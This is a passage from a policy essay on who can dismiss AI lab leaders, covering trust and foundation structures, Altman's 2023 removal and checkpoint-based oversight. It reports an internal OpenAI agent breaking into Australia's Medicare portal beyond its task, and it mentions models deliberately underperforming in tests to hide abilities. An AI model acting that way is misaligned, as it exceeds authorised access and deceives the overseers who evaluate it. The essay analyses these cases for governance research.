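The Trust's formal power to elect a majority of the board has also helped the founders. Because of that power, Nasdaq rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from having an independent nominating committee. The Standard reported that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. If La Nación's account is right, the committee can block the Trust's fourth director.

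These arrangements might change once most of the founders have left. Their 50.1% voting share would disappear, and directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any outside shareholder's attempt to replace them.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has the power to appoint and replace the directors of OpenAI Group, in which it holds a 26% stake. Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a critical commentary, that a special share would let the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sold the entire stake. An international body could in theory hold a similar share without investing in the company, so its member states would not gain a financial reason to welcome a profitable but dangerous model.

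The Foundation is still a poor test of what an independent holder of the power would do, because its board overlaps with the company's. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now sit on both boards, by *OpenAI Report Card*'s count. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor interviewed by Fortune (2026), argues that the directors are not really more constrained than OpenAI's directors were in 2023. He thinks a governance arrangement has to work with future directors, who may be less agreeable than today's.

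The board of the nonprofit that then controlled OpenAI used its removal power on 17 November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal, so the case doesn't show how staff would react to a dismissal over a dangerous model.

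A board can have the legal power to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to make the dismissal last. An international body would face the same danger if the engineers threatened to follow their old chief executive to a rival. Its position would be stronger if it controlled the company's chips, because the engineers could not easily take those with them. Its position might be weaker if American staff thought foreign governments were taking over the company.

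### Could an international body take over such a position?

At Anthropic, the body could try to become the holder of the Trust's share. The trustees can't sell the share, but the company's filing covers what would happen if someone else held it. According to The Standard, the directors would remain bound by the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose even if the holder had no commitment to Anthropic's mission. The body could therefore choose directors who took safety seriously, but it could not order them to favour its member states. It would also have the same difficulty as the Trust over the seventh director.

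The OpenAI Foundation's share would give the body more power, since no committee of founders stands between its holder and the board, but it would be harder to obtain. Both attorneys general would probably have to agree, because the Foundation would be giving up the power they had insisted it keep. The federal government could also object on national security grounds.

The body would then need an internal rule for using the share. Suppose the share elects every director, and fourteen of the body's twenty member states have to agree on each election. The seven states that object to the training run could block the reappointment of the current directors, but the old board would stay in charge, because under Delaware law a director normally stays in office until a successor is elected or the director resigns or is removed. The seven would need seven more states to support replacements, whereas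 at a treaty lab they could end the head's tenure by refusing to renew a fixed term.

A more modest arrangement would keep the Trust and let the international body choose some of its trustees. If the five trustees decide by majority, two international appointees could question the company and argue for a change of directors, while three would control the vote. Anthropic's founders helped to choose the first trustees. Frazier calls reliance on five individuals a gamble on their character. Having several institutions each choose some of the trustees would reduce the risk that one group of friends chooses them all.

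Anthropic already looks for some international experience in its trustees. In a statement Anthropic published when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the Trust, its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, said that it needed leaders who understood how AI affects the balance of power between nations. But knowing about other governments does not make a trustee accountable to them.

Investors may resist any of these arrangements. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) criticise structures that let people with no stake in a company sacrifice its profits for a mission. They compare OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where they think independent guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their intended purpose.

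Part of the objection is that the guardians of AI companies are "self-appointed". An international body could answer this better than a private trust can, because governments would choose its members and could replace them. But it would be as open as a trust to the objection that it was spending other people's money. If it delayed a model for a year, the shareholders would bear the loss, while the member states might gain from having more time to prepare.

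Investors would therefore probably ask for a way to remove the body. Anthropic's original arrangement had one. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was due to grow over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Fried and Reiter, writing before the public offering, called this a "kill switch". If this power survived the offering and the founders' 50.1% counts towards the supermajority, the founders and enough investors could use it together, but investors can't use it alone.

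An international body whose power ended whenever it upset both groups would have little control over a popular chief executive. The share would be secure only if the host state passed a law that stopped the owners from cancelling it, and did not cancel it itself. If Congress were willing to pass such a law, it could instead give the body a direct power to remove unfit managers, with criteria and court review like those for banks. A share makes more sense where a company volunteers it and the host government will tolerate the arrangement but not legislate. The body would then have some influence over who ran the company until the company or the government changed its mind.

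## Whether the power makes a lab more accountable

Officials are accountable when someone can demand an explanation from them, judge it and impose consequences. The case for letting an international body dismiss an AI lab's leaders is that it would make them accountable to everyone their work affects. It rests on four premises:

1. The leaders of an AI lab take decisions that can harm people in other countries.
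2. The governments of those people should be able to impose consequences on the leaders.
3. Rules and fines can't cover every such decision, so someone needs power over the leaders themselves.
4. An international body would use that power better than a single state or the lab's owners.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. For example, someone might want governments to have power over lab leaders but not trust twenty governments to use it together.

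### Harm in another country

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

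OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach occurred. It emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

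One objection is that none of OpenAI's leaders decided to break into Medicare, and that the harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. But people at OpenAI did decide to run internal agents with weaker safeguards and internet access, and they decided how closely to watch them. A more capable agent could do much more damage under the same conditions. The breach was also not isolated. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about security incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended.

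The delay in telling Australia was a human decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to understand more of the facts first.

An AI model can do harm in a country where it isn't on sale. This is a reply to another objection, that many companies can harm foreigners and nobody thinks Australia should help choose the head of a Japanese carmaker. The carmaker has to bring its cars to Australia to sell them, so Australia can inspect them and ban the dangerous ones. A ban on ChatGPT would not have kept out the agent that broke into the portal, because the agent used an unreleased model that OpenAI was still evaluating.

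### What Australia could and could not impose

Australia was able to get an explanation from OpenAI. On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned Kwon in Sydney. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon apologised and told the committee that OpenAI should have informed the people affected much sooner. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

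The government could also criticise OpenAI in public, take the portal offline and review its own security, but it could impose very little on the company. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone. An official brief for the responsible minister had stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. Several Australian AI experts wanted the authorities to prosecute OpenAI. When journalists asked Albanese whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

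*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes answerability, the duty to explain a decision, from accountability, which also requires that the explanation can have consequences. By that standard, OpenAI was answerable to Australia in October but hardly accountable to it.

Australia plans to change this on its own. On 10 November the government announced a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly, refusing independent checks of their models or breaching safety rules. The government will also consider a new offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm, and it intends to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.

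If these laws work, Australia may not need an international body. But a fine only works if the government can collect it. A company with customers and staff in Australia will probably pay, while one with neither could ignore the fine unless courts in its home country enforced it. A smaller or poorer country would have even less bargaining power. Governments also want AI companies to invest, and The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes Australia's as having to balance punishing them against discouraging their investment. If twenty states set the same penalties, none could attract a data centre by being more lenient. That is a good reason for common penalties, but states could adopt them without giving an international body the power to dismiss anyone.

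Governments also probably shouldn't always be responsible for punishing a lab that harms their people. A government that uses the lab's models to watch its own citizens will not want to punish the lab for helping. In that case, letting the victims sue the lab would protect them better. However, lawsuits usually come after the harm, and victims can't sue over an intrusion they never hear about. Governments have agencies that can at least look for hidden intrusions.

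A removal power would not have solved Australia's problem. If OpenAI had been the lab of twenty member states, including Australia, Australia would have needed thirteen other votes to dismiss the head over a breach its own prime minister called minor. When a lab harms only one state, that state must persuade the others to vote with it. A more modest right would have been more useful. If any member state harmed by the lab could require its head to answer questions in person before the council, Altman could not have sent a deputy.

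### A dismissal that lasted four days

Rules have gaps because legislators can't foresee everything a lab's leaders might do. No Australian rule required OpenAI to report the breach within a set time, and the government is now writing one in response. A power to dismiss leaders can cover conduct that no rule mentions, such as waiting a month to disclose bad news.

When OpenAI's board used such a power on Altman in November 2023, it lost control of events within days:

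- On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned from the company the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.
- Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed the board to take Altman back. Talks failed, and on Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch.
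- On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal as a director.
- Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

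Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board and no vote on the dismissal. Its influence came from supplying the computing power OpenAI depended on and from being able to offer jobs to OpenAI's staff. The employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

Member states would avoid some of this if they dismissed the head of a treaty lab. The staff would have no shares to lose, and they would find it harder to push out the council's members, since they can't force a government to give up its seat.

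But the staff could still leave, and more easily than OpenAI's could, if private companies paid better. They would have nowhere else to do the same work legally only if the lab had a worldwide monopoly, like the one Hausenloy and colleagues propose. A government could also make an offer like Microsoft's. A member state that had voted to keep the head and lost could offer the head and the best engineers a national lab of their own. The treaty could forbid members from hiring a head for two years after dismissal, though a state angry enough to start a rival lab might ignore the ban.

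The council could improve its chances by avoiding two of the board's mistakes. The board never gave a detailed public reason for the dismissal, so employees had little basis for judging it. It also had no successor ready who would stay loyal to it. The council could publish its findings and appoint an acting head the engineers respect.

It is hard to know how much stronger. Many of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave, but they did so while their colleagues were signing it, and the board gave way before it became clear how many would have left.

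### Controlling the decision instead

A body that only wants to stop a dangerous training run can avoid this fight by refusing the run. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, designs such a power for a project run by the United States government, and an international lab could copy much of it. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over the training of larger models and over what the project uses them for internally. The board would vote at four checkpoints in the life of each model:

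- before the main training starts
- after the main training but before further training adjusts the model
- before the project uses the model internally
- whenever the model is to get access to more systems, data or computing power

At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead is safe enough. The board could approve it only by a supermajority. If the teams couldn't make the case, the project would not go past that checkpoint.

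If the twenty-state lab's council had to approve each checkpoint by a two-thirds majority, the seven objecting states could stop the disputed run. They would no longer have to argue about whether the run counts as a new programme, because the treaty would list the checkpoints.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately. A designated contact person would carry out the request and keep away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person requesting the pause might have an hour to justify it in writing. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that someone could misuse this power to sabotage the project. The approval requirement would limit the damage.

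Refusing a run is also less likely to provoke a revolt, since the staff keep their jobs and their boss. But it is an imperfect substitute for removal, because the board judges evidence that the lab's own teams have prepared. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and that a model might deliberately do badly in tests to hide its abilities. If the head also presents the evidence misleadingly, the board may approve things it would otherwise have refused.

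The other weakness is that a list of checkpoints, like a list of rules, has gaps. OpenAI's month of silence towards Australia would not have come to the board, because it was not a decision to train or use a model.

### Evaluators with desks and evaluators with powers

Outside evaluators inside the lab could make the board less dependent on the head. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving such evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, citing bank supervision as a model, and OpenAI promised to match this. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the step but think it leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it, and the supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and finally act, for instance by freezing a product. Evaluators inside a lab have none of these powers or protections, even with the right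 to publish.

The paper proposes turning the evaluators into supervisors. A pooled fund would pay them, so no lab would pay its own evaluators, and they would not report to the chief executive. By contract, they could stop training runs above a set amount of computing power, releases of models above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox (a closed test environment). Three of the paper's authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, an interest they disclose. The paper also states that the theories it draws on don't establish that its measures would work.

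The Medicare breach gives a rough way to compare these powers.

| Power | June: the agent breaks in | August: OpenAI knows and has not told Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the head | No use, because no outsider knows | No use, for the same reason |
| A board with checkpoints | It could have refused to let the agent use the internet | No use, because telling a victim is not a checkpoint |
| Embedded evaluators | They might have noticed the break-in | They could have told Australia, if their contract allowed it |
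| Supervisors who can stop agents | They could have kept the agent in a sandbox | They could have told Australia on the same condition, and stopped such agents until OpenAI did |

A removal power would have been useless by itself, because nobody outside OpenAI knew there was anything to punish. Evaluators might not have known either. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in the related case of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's own engineers, who had full access, saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

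Removal is still necessary even with evaluators and checkpoints. If a supervisor orders the lab to keep its agents in a sandbox and the head quietly lets them out, a second order will not help much. A head takes a warning seriously when he or she expects something worse to follow. Removal is best used as the last step, for a head who has misled the evaluators, ignored an order or let the same violation happen three times. This is a much narrower role than replacing heads whose decisions the council dislikes, and it leaves most of the oversight to people who can see what the lab is doing.

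### Many overseers

Economists call someone who delegates work a principal and the person who does the work an agent (not to be confused with an AI agent). An agent with several principals who want different things has a multiple-principals problem. The principals send conflicting signals, the agent can follow the most convenient ones, and each principal can blame the others when something goes wrong.

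Even if twenty states acted only by voting in one council, they could dismiss the lab's head without agreeing on what the lab should do differently. Suppose dismissing a head and appointing a successor each take fourteen votes. Eight states think the head is reckless, seven think the head is too slow and five are content. The eight and the seven together have enough votes to dismiss the head, but they can't agree on a successor. A more cautious candidate gets eight votes and a bolder one gets seven. The lab is left with an acting head who can't tell from the dismissal whether to speed up or slow down. If there is an accident, the cautious states will blame the impatient ones, who will probably answer that the vacancy caused it.

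Germany's constitution prevents this by allowing parliament to dismiss the chancellor only by electing a successor in the same vote. Under that rule, the eight states and the seven could not have combined to remove the head, and the lab would have kept a head whom fifteen of the twenty states disliked. That seems tolerable if the council can still suspend the head in an emergency, because the states that fear recklessness need a way to act before agreeing on a replacement.

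The problem gets worse when states have means of pressure besides their votes. One state may pay a third of the budget, another may host the data centre, and another may control the supply of chips. Each can privately make demands of the head. The council can forbid this, as CERN's Convention does, but it can't easily prove that a late payment was a threat.

Sahoo and colleagues give a formula for how responsibility fades as more people share it. With *n* actors in a chain, the enforceable share of responsibility is α<sup>*n*−1</sup>/*n*, where α is the chance that each further actor coordinates with the rest. They set α at 0.95, so the share is about 13% with six actors and would be about 2% with twenty. They assume, rather than derive, that a binding veto raises it to 100%. The model has not been tested on real institutions, and its numbers should not be taken literally. It does help clarify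 the disagreement about an international body. Twenty governments that lobby the head separately resemble a long chain, but if one vote binds them all, they are closer to a single actor with a veto.

Research on existing international organisations gives some reason for pessimism. Lall (2017), in *Beyond Institutional Design*, compared how well international organisations perform, relying partly on governments' own evaluations, and found that those with more independence from states in practice tended to do better. Lall argues that states using an organisation for narrow national ends are a bigger obstacle to good performance than officials who go their own way, and that formal rules can't guarantee independence. If that is right, a removal power gives states another way to pursue those ends at the expense of performance.

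The finding may not carry over fully to an AI lab. States might leave well-run organisations alone, in which case good performance would partly explain the independence. The stakes also differ, because an official who goes astray at a development agency can waste money for years before it becomes a catastrophe, while the head of an AI lab might cause one with a single training run.

The strongest states also tend to get more than their share of influence. Forethought's plan would give the United States 52% of the votes, but a state can dominate without a voting advantage. The United States got José Bustani dismissed from the chemical weapons organisation even though every member had one vote. *Who Runs the International System?* (Novosad and Werker, 2019) examined the nationality of the most senior officials in the UN Secretariat over about sixty years. It found that small, rich democracies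 such as the Nordic countries were the most overrepresented for their size, and that economic and military power and spending on diplomacy also helped a country win posts. Officials don't necessarily favour their own country, so this is only indirect evidence of capture. But a government that had won a top job at an AI lab would probably defend its national against dismissal.

An international body could be flawed and still be the best available choice. If the United States alone could dismiss the head of an American lab, harm to Australians would count only as far as the US government cared about it. A lab's owners have even less reason to care, and OpenAI's investors were among those who wanted Sam Altman back after the board dismissed him in November 2023. An international body would at least give the harmed country a vote and a place to make its case. A competent national regulator would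 be faster. An international body has the advantage mainly where the harm crosses borders, and only if no single state can approve or block a dismissal.

### Would leaders hide bad news?

A head who can lose the job over an incident has a reason to hide it. Suppose the council discovers one in ten of the incidents that a head hides, and always dismisses the head when it does. Reporting is then safer for the head only if it carries less than a 10% risk of dismissal. Kwon's admission that Australia might never have found the Medicare breach suggests that the chance of discovery can be low. If the council readily dismissed heads who reported incidents honestly, heads would soon stop reporting them.

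One remedy is to make discovery more likely. If embedded evaluators raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 60%, the head would be better off reporting even if doing so carried a 50% risk of dismissal. The other remedy is to make reporting less risky. Under the Australian plans, companies that report incidents in time are expected to get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, a repost of another outlet's story. An AI lab's treaty could likewise bar dismissing the head solely for an incident he or she reports within three days, and make hiding an incident a ground for dismissal in every case.

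A careless head could abuse this protection by promptly reporting every incident. The protection should therefore cover a single incident but not a pattern, and the council should be free to ask why a head has filed five reports in a year.

### Who can remove the overseers?

If the council keeps a dangerous head in office, someone should be able to hold the council to account. Each government can replace its own delegate, and voters in a democracy can replace their government. But if fourteen other states keep a head whose agents repeatedly break into Australian systems, Australian voters cannot vote any of those governments out. Voters in the fourteen states could, but they have not been harmed, and few of them will choose a government based on how it voted on the head of an AI lab.

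Publishing the votes would help a little. Rosenbacke and colleagues want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, and want those decisions reviewed, because bank supervisors have often failed by not using their powers. The Swiss supervisor used many of its powers on Credit Suisse over the years but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023. A failed motion to suspend an AI lab's head would leave a record of which states voted against it and why. If the accident that the motion's supporters had predicted then happened, parliaments in those states would know whom to question.

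A public record might also lead delegates to protect themselves by dismissing the head too readily. A delegate who votes to keep a head who then causes an accident will look foolish, while few people will ever know whether a dismissed head would have caused one. Reviewers can reduce this bias by judging delegates on what they knew when they voted rather than on the outcome.

The body will also have officials of its own, such as supervisors and judges, and the states must decide who can remove them. Rosenbacke and colleagues outline a small independent body that could serve as a model. Its only job would be to publish judgements on whether labs had shown who can stop their systems. Its five to seven members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. No contributor could provide more than 20% of its money, and it would need two years' funding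 before publishing its first judgement. The outline lists the backgrounds the members should have but not who would choose them.

Removal by colleagues keeps governments and labs out of the decision, but it favours whichever group is larger. In a body of seven, removing one member takes four of the other six votes. A bloc of four can therefore expel the other three one at a time, while those three can never remove anyone in the bloc. For officials who could dismiss the head of an AI lab or stop its agents, it would be safer to allow removal only for misconduct and to have judges from outside the body decide whether it occurred.

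Those judges would need a rule for their own removal too. As Rosenbacke and colleagues write, "There is no last checker, only the next one." Part of their answer is that the body would dissolve if no lab or fund had taken part after two years. The overseer of an AI lab could not safely dissolve this way, because the lab would keep operating without it. Its mandate could still expire every few years unless the states renewed it, provided that large training runs had to stop until they did. A lab that wanted to keep training would then have a reason to press for renewal, and states that wanted less oversight could not get it by letting the mandate lapse.
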